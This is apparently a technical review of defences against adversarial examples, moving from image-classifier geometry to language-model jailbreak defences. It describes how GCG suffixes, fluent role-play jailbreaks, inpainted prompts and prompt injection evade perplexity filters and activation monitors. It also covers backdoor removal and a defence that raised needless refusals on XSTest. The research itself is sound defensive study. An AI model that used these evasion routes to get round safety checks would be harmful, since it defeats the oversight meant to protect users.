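Knowing the density exactly would barely help detect such an attack. Moving a point's first coordinate from 0 to 3.09 lowers the natural logarithm of its density by 3.09²/2, or 4.8. Among natural inputs, this logarithm has a standard deviation of √(3,072/2), or 39, so the attack shifts it by only an eighth of a standard deviation. A detector that rejects the least dense 5% of natural inputs would reject about 6% of the adversarial ones. Someone who looked only at the first coordinate would notice a value of 3.09, but there are infinitely many directions to check, and the attacker knows which one matters.

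A flat boundary is in fact the arrangement of errors that is best for the defender. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, use as their main tool. Let A be any set of points, and let A_η be the set of all points within distance η of A. Write Φ(a) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. If A has mass Φ(a), then

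mass of A_η ≥ Φ(a + η).

For errors of mass 0.001, a is −3.09. Setting η to 3.09 gives Φ(0) = 0.5, so at least half of all inputs lie within 3.09 of an error, whatever shape the errors have. The two sides of the inequality are equal when the errors form a half-space, and any other shape brings the errors at least as close to the rest of the data. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure.

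### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, built a dataset of points on two spheres with the same centre, of radius 1 and 1.3. The classifier must identify which sphere each point lies on. The data are uniform on each sphere, so all points on the same sphere have the same density, and a density score cannot distinguish between them.

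In 500 dimensions, they trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points and tested it on 20 million more, all of which it classified correctly. They then searched for errors by gradient descent, returning to the sphere after each step so that the search never left the data manifold. From a random point on the inner sphere, the nearest error they found was on average 0.18 away, while the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. When they repeated the experiment with fewer than 100 dimensions, they found no errors with the same attack.

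They proved that this closeness doesn't depend on the network. If a model misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error can be at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n.

In 500 dimensions, this gives a distance of 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.21 for an error rate of one in a million, so making errors ten thousand times rarer only doubles the distance. Three networks of very different sizes, one with eight layers and 29 million parameters, all came close to this limit. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that on this dataset, the only way to become much more robust is to make fewer errors, and that adversarial examples have no distinguishing mark for a detector to find.

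The limit applies only to classifiers that make some errors, and a perfect one exists here. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid defined by 500 coefficients, all of which must lie between 0.59 and 1 for the network to be perfect. When it was trained on an unlimited supply of points, all 500 were correct and it had no adversarial examples. When it was trained on a million points, it made no errors in 20 million tests, but well over half of its coefficients were wrong. These mistakes cancelled out on random points, but an attacker could pick directions in which they didn't. Even when training started from a perfect set of coefficients, it lowered the average loss but produced adversarial examples within 1,000 steps.

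Some methods use the structure of the problem to solve it with much less data. In many dimensions, two random points on the inner sphere are nearly always about 1.41 apart, two on the outer sphere about 1.84, and one from each about 1.64. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) links every pair of points closer together than a threshold just above 1.41, which joins the inner points into one cluster and leaves the outer points isolated. The resulting classifier makes almost no errors on natural or adversarial points. A nearest-neighbour classifier fails on the same data because outer points are closer to inner points than to each other.

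### A limit for generated images

Nobody thinks photographs lie on a sphere. Fawzi and colleagues assumed something closer to reality, namely that a generator g turns a random Gaussian code z into an image, and that g is smooth. In the simplest case, smoothness means that moving the code by some distance moves the image by at most L times as much. If no class covers more than half of the images, then for any classifier at all, the share of images whose label the classifier changes within distance η is at least

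1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η² / (2L²)).

For η = 2L, this is 83%. The altered images are outputs of the generator, so they are on the manifold, and a detector for off-manifold images would flag none of them. If L is small compared with √d, where d is the length of the code, the changes are also small relative to a typical image.

The bound counts any change in the classifier's answer, including a correct one, as when a 3 has turned into an 8, so it also applies to human vision. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if people are robust to small changes, no smooth generator with a very long code can accurately model natural images.

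Fawzi and colleagues compared real classifiers with this limit, using a generator with 100-number codes and measuring perturbations relative to the typical length of an image. For CIFAR-10, the bound implies that a change of at most 10% is enough to fool any classifier on a quarter of the images. For an adversarially trained network, 0.83% was enough if the altered image had to stay on the manifold, and 0.20% if it didn't. On SVHN, the bound was 36%, and the best network's figures were 3.1% and 1.4%. These classifiers were therefore far less robust than the bound allows, although the bound may be loose because it uses a single smoothness figure for the whole generator.

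Fawzi and colleagues also proved a guarantee for any classifier modified to first move each input to the nearest image the generator can produce. If an on-manifold attack needs a distance r to change the original classifier's answer, an unrestricted attack on the modified one needs at least r/2. Exact knowledge of the manifold would therefore reduce the problem to errors on the manifold, which projection does not remove, as the attacks on Defense-GAN showed.

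### Small, separated sets

The impossibility results all assume that the data are spread out in some way. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) sets out the main versions. One assumes that the distribution has strong concentration of measure, like a sphere or a uniform cube, and that the classifier makes some errors. Another shows that adversarial examples are inevitable even for a perfect classifier, but it assumes that the data fill a cube and that the density of each class stays below a fixed ceiling. Photographs may not satisfy either version's assumptions about the data.

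In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved that if a classifier is robust to perturbations of length ε on all but a share δ of the data, then at least one class must have all but δ of its mass in a region whose volume is at most C·exp(−nε), where n is the number of dimensions and C is the volume the classifier assigns to that class. For images with 3,072 dimensions, scaled to lie within distance 1 of the centre, robustness at ε = 0.1 requires all but δ of that class to fit into about 10⁻¹³³ of the volume the classifier assigns to it. People recognise objects despite small perturbations, so Pal and colleagues infer that natural images probably are this concentrated.

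Concentration alone isn't sufficient, because two classes could concentrate in the same small region. Pal and colleagues therefore also require the classes to be separated. Let S_k be a set that holds all but a share δ of class k, and suppose that at most a share γ of the class lies within 2ε of any other class's set. Then a classifier exists that is wrong on at most δ + γ of the data under perturbations of length ε. When the sets are fully separated, this classifier gives label k to everything within ε of S_k. If an attacker moves a point of S_k by ε, the point is still within ε of S_k. It can't also be within ε of another class's set, because it would then have started within 2ε of that set.

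In this construction, the classifier needs the distance from an input to each class's set. The density within the set doesn't matter, which is a good reason to doubt that better density scores are what defenders lack. The proof also gives no general method for finding the sets from training data, but Pal and colleagues built a classifier with guarantees for the special case where each class lies near a flat, low-dimensional surface, and tested it on MNIST.

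Measurements also indicate that there is room for more robustness. On MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues found a half-space that contains 1% of the digits and is on average 6.59 away from a digit. An ordinary network made errors on 0.7% of the digits, and its nearest errors were on average only 1.3 away. The half-space shows that an error rate of 1% doesn't force errors to be close to the digits, although it isn't the error set of any real classifier.

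Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, made this kind of search systematic. For a given error rate α, they looked for a region with mass at least α that has as little data as possible within distance ε of it. They restricted the search to simple shapes, such as everything outside a collection of boxes, and proved that the answer approaches the true limit as the shapes become more complex and the number of samples grows. For most settings on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the best robust models of the time were far below the limit. Mahloujifar and colleagues caution that learning a classifier with such an error region may be much harder than showing that the region exists, or even infeasible. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen a lot since 2019, so the gap must have narrowed.

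### Conditions that would be sufficient

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, ask what a model would need besides the ability to recognize unfamiliar inputs, and they give two conditions.

1. *The model has the right invariances.* If a transformation, such as shifting a picture, never changes the true label, it never changes the model's answer either. The model is also certain and correct on every training image, and therefore on every transformed copy.
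2. *The model is uncertain everywhere else.* A continuous model must stay confident and correct within some small ball around each of those images. Outside all the balls, its uncertainty has to exceed a fixed level.

In the proof, an attacker's input is either inside one of the balls, where the model classifies it correctly, or outside them all, where the model has low confidence and can abstain. The invariances rule out a trivial solution in which the model recognises its training images and rejects everything else. Such a model would satisfy the second condition but be useless. With the right invariances, the balls surround enough transformed images to cover the natural inputs the model will receive.

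On the concentric spheres, a network without the right invariances needs an enormous number of samples to remove every error. A model that ignores rotations needs one training point from each sphere, because rotating that point reaches every other point on the same sphere. Gal and Smith use this to reconcile the results on the spheres with earlier work that detected attacks on MNIST by their low density. Adversarial examples can lie in dense regions if a model lacks the right invariances, but only in sparse regions if it has them.

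Their theorem does not show that any real model meets the conditions, as they point out. Nobody can list all the transformations that leave the label of a photograph unchanged, and convolutional networks capture only some of them. The proof also does not specify how large the balls are. If a network's answer changes quickly around its training images, the balls are tiny, and the uncertainty has to rise within a very short distance of those images. Many genuine photographs would then fall outside the balls and be rejected.

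Measures of uncertainty also have gaps. Gal and Smith compared two ways of averaging over many networks that fit the same data. One, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), is slow and accurate. The other, dropout, takes less computation and is the method Feinman and colleagues used alongside kernel density. On a synthetic dataset made from MNIST, where Gal and Smith knew the true density, HMC's uncertainty followed the density closely. An attack with a budget of 0.1 changed 14% of HMC's answers, not much more than the 10% changed by random noise of the same size. For a single ordinary network, the attack changed 52% of answers and the noise changed 3%.

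On real MNIST digits, dropout left "holes", places far from any training data where the network's uncertainty was still low. Gal and Smith found them by checking a grid of codes in a generator's latent space, and produced meaningless images that the network classified with high confidence. Averaging several dropout networks closed some of the holes. HMC has far fewer holes and comes closest to meeting the second condition, but it doesn't scale to large datasets, so defenders can't use it on realistic problems.

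### Classifiers that compare class densities

Most of the defences so far attach a density score to an ordinary classifier. A generative classifier uses densities to classify in the first place. It learns a separate density p(x | y) for each class y and applies Bayes' rule,

p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) · p(y),

so it labels a picture "cat" if the picture is more probable as a cat than as anything else. This removes the dependence on coordinates, because comparing two classes at the same point involves only a ratio of densities. The simplicity of the picture should also mostly cancel out, since it affects the density under every class.

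With exact class densities, this classifier would make the fewest errors possible on natural data, but attacks could still exploit inputs that never occur naturally. Suppose the sevens in a dataset hardly vary in some direction and the ones vary a little more. A small step in that direction can make an image of a seven extremely improbable as a seven and slightly less improbable as a one. The classifier would then label it a one, even with exact densities, though a person still sees a seven. The classifier therefore also needs to reject inputs whose density is below some threshold under every class, and which inputs those are again depends on the choice of coordinates.

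*Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, 2019) builds generative classifiers, called deep Bayes classifiers, from variational autoencoders. It uses the same densities to classify images and to reject improbable ones, so an attacker can't exploit a mismatch between two separate models. It tries four designs, which differ in how the label, the hidden code and the image depend on one another.

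On MNIST, the classifiers got more than 98% of clean digits right. Under PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, their accuracy ranged from 2.3% to 29.7%. Adding momentum to the attack cut the most robust design's accuracy to about 5%. The adversarially trained network that Zizzo and colleagues used did far better at the same budget. One strength of the generative classifiers was that when the C&W attack fooled them, the altered digits often looked ambiguous to people too, so the attacker had to change what the picture showed.

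Photographs were harder for these models. The fully generative designs classified fewer than half of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, so Li and colleagues ran their main tests on aeroplanes and frogs alone. On images that every model had classified correctly before the attack, their models kept 67% to 84% accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.05, more than the ordinary classifiers in the comparison. But the density thresholds failed to detect attacks with a budget of 0.1, even though the changes were plainly visible. Li and colleagues suspect that their models, which measured errors pixel by pixel, were poorly suited to photographs.

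Li and colleagues got better results when they replaced the pixels with features from VGG16, an ordinary convolutional network. Clean accuracy on all ten CIFAR-10 classes rose to about 90%, and the system was more robust than VGG16 alone. Features from a middle layer worked considerably better than features from near the output, which fits the evidence that late layers have already merged adversarial images with natural ones. In most of these tests, the attacker knew the classifier but not the detector. They also tried attacking both together and found that evading the detector made it harder to fool the classifier, but they designed that attack themselves.

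At about the same time, Schott and co-authors developed a similar approach called analysis by synthesis. For each class, it searches for the code that best reproduces the input, then favours the class that explains the input best. It was also robust on MNIST. Li and colleagues note that it needs thousands of random codes and tens of optimisation steps for each pair of image and class, which makes it hard to apply to larger problems.

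Diffusion models estimate class densities much better than small autoencoders do. A diffusion classifier adds noise to an image and uses the model to predict that noise, once for each possible label. It picks the label with the smallest average error, because the error, suitably weighted over many noise levels, gives a lower bound on log p(x | y). With ten classes and 100 noisy copies of the image, classifying one image takes 1,000 runs of the network.

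A diffusion classifier compares bounds on the densities, not the exact densities, so an attacker can look for inputs on which the bound for the right class is unusually loose. The network that computes the bounds is the same kind of denoiser that attackers have already learned to exploit in diffusion purification. The classifier needs the same tests as those purifiers before anyone can trust its robustness figures. These tests take a lot of compute because an exact gradient has to pass through every run of the denoiser.

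## Do the same assumptions hold in language models?

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. The best-known attack on such a model is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets it to do something its developers trained it to refuse. Density defences for language models use the same reasoning as those for images. Safety training covers only some prompts, so jailbreaks might lie where training examples were rare.

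The perturbation budget doesn't apply to language models, because a jailbreak need not resemble any harmless original. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild et al., 2023) points out that people don't check the inputs to a language model, so an attacker gains little by hiding the changes. It proposes limiting the attacker's computation rather than the size of the perturbation, and its own tests allowed 513,000 model evaluations. Tramèr's method of turning a detector into a classifier doesn't apply directly either, because it needs a distance between inputs.

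Text is also discrete. An attacker can brighten a pixel by 1/255 but can't change a word by 1%, which makes the search for an attack much slower. Jain and colleagues estimate that an attack takes 100,000 to a million times as much computation as one on an image classifier. Discreteness also helps the defender because a string of tokens has a probability rather than a density, so a change of coordinates can't turn a likely prompt into an unlikely one. This advantage disappears inside the model, where each token becomes a vector (its embedding) and each layer turns these vectors into new ones (hidden states).

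### Filters for improbable text

The simplest density defence rejects prompts with high perplexity, which measures how improbable a language model makes the text. For a prompt x of n tokens,

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)).

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20.

Jain and colleagues tested this filter on GCG, an automated attack that adds a 20-token suffix to a harmful request. The suffix usually looks like gibberish. On five small models, the filter caught at least 99% of the attacks. They had set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in their dataset, so the filter detects the suffix but lets every one of those requests through without it.

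Because perplexity is an average, a long prompt can hide a short suffix. If 180 ordinary tokens have a perplexity of 20 and a 20-token suffix has a perplexity of 1,000, the whole prompt's perplexity is only about 30. Jain and colleagues therefore also checked the text in windows of ten tokens. The two versions of the filter wrongly flagged an average of 6.3% and 8.9% of ordinary instructions. Jain and colleagues considered this too many for a filter that discards prompts, and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences.

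A version of GCG that also optimised for low perplexity nearly always got past the whole-prompt filter. Only about 20% of its prompts got past the windowed filter, and at that point the attack worked about as well as a plain request. This result is much better than density detectors achieved for images, but it depended on the weakness of the text optimisers available in 2023.

Attackers can also get past a perplexity filter by writing fluent prompts. Google's report *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that such a filter worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable text and poorly against one that produced readable text. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) collected 100 jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources, mostly fluent requests that relied on role-play, invented personas or hypothetical scenarios.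 Their perplexity filter flagged none of them in 3,000 trials, even though nobody had adapted the prompts to evade it. Because the trials reused the same 100 prompts, the true detection rate for such prompts could still be as high as 3%, which would hardly help. Perplexity measures only how predictable the wording is, and these prompts are harmful because of what they ask for.

### Detectors fitted to normal activations

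Hidden states might separate prompts by meaning, which perplexity can't do. Some detectors model only the activations that normal prompts produce, so in principle they can catch new attacks. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) trains an autoencoder on safe inputs alone. The method first reduces the model's activations to a safety representation with values for the different layers, and the autoencoder learns how these values normally vary together. The detector flags any input whose representation the autoencoder can't rebuild accurately. The tests cover six kinds of attack.

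*Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) describes FrameShield, a detector that looks for unusual framing. Framing here means how a prompt presents its request.

1. A small trained network splits a hidden state into one vector for the goal of the request and another for its framing.
2. The detector computes the mean and covariance of the framing vectors for about 1,200 benign prompts.
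3. It discards the directions that account for 80% of the variance.
4. It computes a new prompt's squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean in the remaining directions, and flags the prompt if this exceeds the 95th percentile.

The remaining directions are the low-variance ones, which were also the useful ones for detecting unfamiliar images. However, FrameShield isn't trained only on normal data, because the network in the first step learned from both harmful and benign prompts.

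Farzam and colleagues tested FrameShield on eight models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. The version that uses the last hidden layer had an accuracy of 58% to 82%. A second version compares benign and harmful examples to pick a layer from the second half of the network, so it depends even more on known attacks. Its accuracy was 74% to 94%. JBShield, an earlier detector that also uses harmful examples to choose its layers, had an accuracy of 59% to 75%.

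A threshold at the 95th percentile should give a false-positive rate of about 5%, but the results imply a far higher rate on some models. Farzam and colleagues report both accuracy and the F1 score, which is 2TP / (2TP + errors), where TP is the number of jailbreaks caught. With Llama 2 7B and the last layer, accuracy was 58% and F1 was 0.70. Errors therefore made up 42% of the test and caught jailbreaks about 49%, so benign prompts that the detector accepted made up only 9%. The same calculation gives 48% for Llama 3 8B. If both models received the same prompts, about half were benign, and FrameShield wrongly flagged roughly four-fifths of those on Llama 2. On Llama 3, it flagged about the intended 5% of them and caught two-thirds of the jailbreaks.

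False-positive rates also depend on which benign prompts the test includes. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that JBShield flagged one of 805 ordinary instructions and none of 1,000 prompts designed to provoke unnecessary refusals. It attributes these low rates to permissive detection rules. The figures from Farzam and colleagues imply that JBShield flagged about a quarter of their benign prompts on Llama 3 8B. Those prompts come in many framings, which probably makes them harder to tell from jailbreaks. JBShield may also have been calibrated differently in the two tests.

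Farzam and colleagues argue that FrameShield should generalise to new harmful goals because it ignores the goal. For the same reason, it may accept a harmful request in ordinary wording. Their main test doesn't measure performance on new types of attack, because the test prompts come from the same collection as the training prompts.

### Classifiers trained on known attacks

Other detectors learn the difference between benign prompts and known jailbreaks. EEG-Defender, for example, computes the average hidden state of each group at layers 1 to 24 of Vicuna 7B, then checks which average a new prompt is closer to. *SALLIE* (2026), which uses EEG-Defender as a baseline, contrasts it with a detector that measures only the distance from benign examples. A classifier that uses both groups doesn't depend on jailbreaks being rare. It can detect a dense cluster of attacks as easily as a sparse one,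 but there is no particular reason to expect it to detect a new kind of attack.

In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) trained classifiers on every layer of eight models, including GPT-J, several versions of Llama and Mistral, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. They compressed each layer's activations to 20 numbers per prompt. Jailbreaks became distinguishable from benign prompts within the first few layers.

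They then used the classifiers while the model was running to skip any layer whose classifier gave the prompt more than a 70% chance of being a jailbreak. They tested this on a version of Llama 3.1 8B without its safety training, using 100 jailbreaks and 100 benign prompts. Skipping layers stopped 78 of the jailbreaks and disrupted the answers to six benign prompts. Skipping only the attention components, which move information between tokens, stopped 61 jailbreaks and disrupted eight benign answers. They counted an incoherent answer to a jailbreak as a success for the defence, so it may have stopped some of the 78 more by damaging the model than by recognising the attack.

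Most of the 22 jailbreaks that still worked were requests for the model to adopt a persona, even though the training data contained many such prompts. The training and test jailbreaks also came from related collections, and Kadali and Papalexakis did not test optimised attacks such as GCG, so the results give little idea of how the method would do on unseen attack types. The test used only 100 benign prompts, so the true rate of disruption to such prompts could be anywhere from about 2% to 13%. Even the 600 benign text prompts in *SALLIE*'s test set would be too few to measure a false-positive rate of one in a thousand.

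Monitors of language-model activations have also failed under adaptive attack.

### Training on perturbed hidden states

Latent adversarial training tries to make a model behave well in regions of latent space that known inputs don't reach. Let f be the layers up to a chosen point and g the layers after it. In the version that Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) describe in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, the objective is

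min over θ of Σ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(g(f(x) + δ), y),

where θ stands for the model's parameters, δ is a change to the hidden state, and y is the desired output. This is ordinary adversarial training with the perturbation moved from the input to a hidden layer. Casper and colleagues don't expect a real attacker to have access to the hidden states. They hope that changing the states directly will trigger failures whose inputs nobody has found yet, so that training can remove them.

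On ImageNet, latent adversarial training gave better trade-offs between clean accuracy and robustness to 18 unseen attacks than ordinary adversarial training. The gains in text classification were much smaller. Casper and colleagues also tried using the method to remove backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. In a language model, it did better than adversarial training applied to embeddings with one dataset and worse with another, and some training runs made the backdoors stronger.

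Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) used targeted perturbations in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. Each training prompt comes with a harmless reply y and a harmful reply ỹ. The inner search looks for a perturbation δ that makes ỹ more likely, and the training step then teaches the model to give y despite δ. They perturbed layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 at once.

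On Llama 3 8B, Sheshadri and colleagues compared ordinary refusal training with refusal training that also perturbed the embeddings and hidden states. The perturbations lowered the success rate of PAIR, an attack in which another language model rewrites the prompt, from 14.3% to 3.3%, and that of GCG from 3.9% to 0.9%. They also lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 63.9% to 61.3%. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of perturbing the hidden states from that of perturbing the embeddings. On Llama 2 7B, where the researchers also tested perturbing the embeddings alone, perturbing both gave the best average robustness. Training with both took less than 1/700 of the computation of another method that trained on GCG suffixes.

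The targeted version of latent adversarial training removed backdoors more reliably. Sheshadri and colleagues tested it on five models, each with a different backdoor trigger, and trained them without knowing the triggers. Standard preference training did little to remove the harmful behaviour and made one backdoor stronger, while adding latent perturbations greatly reduced the behaviour in all five models. They tested only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and they still found jailbreaks by hand.

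### States that no text produces

Some perturbed hidden states may not match any real input. There are finitely many prompts of a given length, so they produce finitely many hidden states, and almost every point between those states corresponds to no prompt of that length. Similarly, *MixAT* (2025) notes that perturbed embeddings generally don't correspond to any tokens.

Casper and colleagues acknowledge this and regard it as a strength. If a model behaved well at every point within ε of a hidden state, it would also behave well on any real prompt whose state fell in that region, including prompts nobody has thought of. The argument holds only if the search finds the worst points and jailbreaks produce states close enough to those of the training prompts. Training on unreachable states can also use up some of the model's capacity for no benefit. To keep the perturbations relevant, Casper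 and colleagues limit each unit's activation to the range it takes on natural inputs in the same batch. This limit is loose because each unit can stay within its normal range while the units together form a combination that never occurs.

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence for the objection, although the study perturbed embeddings rather than hidden layers. It examined prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that an AI agent reads. Training Llama 3.1 8B on a fixed set of text attacks reduced the attack success rate to 1.8%, compared with 2.2% to 7.0% for six versions of training with perturbed embeddings. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge, the lowest score among those six versions was 25.9%, compared with 46.7% after training on text attacks. Chen and colleagues used text attacks for the rest of their work, partly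 because real attackers have to supply text.

But their test may have missed a benefit. When they trained the same model on strong attacks written as text, attacks in this test succeeded 2.3% of the time, also slightly worse than 1.8%. Yet this training made the model much more robust to adaptive attacks. The test didn't detect that improvement, so it could also have missed a similar one from perturbing embeddings. Theoretical work also supports perturbing embeddings. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis based on in-context learning, the ability of a model to learn from examples in its prompt, that helps explain why such training protects against jailbreaks written as text.

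### Does rare mean harmful?

Plenty of unusual text is harmless. Code, web addresses and mathematics can have high perplexity and set off false alarms, according to Google's report. *DecipherGuard* (2025) found that a perplexity filter caught 28.67% of disguised unsafe prompts, including ones translated into Zulu. Millions of people speak Zulu, and such a filter would be just as likely to flag their ordinary questions. The same filter caught only 15.86% of undisguised unsafe prompts, since most harmful requests use ordinary words.

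In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on perturbed states protects a model against natural-looking prompts. They note that a model may refuse a complicated optimised attack but comply when someone puts the same request in the past tense or another language. In one of their attacks, inpainting, a diffusion language model writes prompts that could plausibly have led to a given harmful reply. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on 100 harmful behaviours. XSTest contains harmless requests that look harmful, so a higher figure there means fewer unnecessary refusals.

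| Training | GCG success | Random variations, success | Inpainting success | XSTest compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39% | 99% | 98% | 66.0% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9% | 0% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Inpainted prompts only | 20% | 88% | 23% | 53.6% |
| Inpainted prompts and perturbed embeddings | 8% | 0% | 32% | 46.4% |

Latent adversarial training stopped nearly all the optimised and random attacks but had almost no effect on inpainted jailbreaks. It also made the model refuse many more of the harmless requests in XSTest. The perturbations evidently prepared the model for strange inputs near the training prompts, but the inpainted jailbreaks and the XSTest requests were not strange in that way.

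The sparse-region idea can still explain these failures if rarity is measured relative to the safety training data. Requests in the past tense are common in natural language but may be nearly absent from the examples used to train the model to refuse. Hu and colleagues describe such prompts as natural inputs just outside the training distribution, and they respond by broadening the training data's coverage. When they raised the number of inpainted prompts for each harmful behaviour from one to 16, the success rate of inpainting fell from 54% to 22%.

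This version of the idea is much more useful for training than for detection. A safety dataset covers only a tiny part of natural language, so a detector that flags whatever is rare in that dataset would flag most of what people ask. If the detector instead measured rarity against natural language as a whole, it would accept the past-tense request.

Hu and colleagues also compared training on the 16 most effective inpainted prompts for each behaviour with training on the 16 least effective. At the same level of compliance with harmless requests, the most effective prompts gave 78% robustness to inpainting, compared with 39% for the least effective. They conclude that training prompts need to come from the high-likelihood region of natural attacks. But they ranked the prompts by how likely each was to draw out the harmful reply, not by how common its wording was. The experiment therefore shows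 the value of training on effective prompts, but not whether those prompts need to be common.
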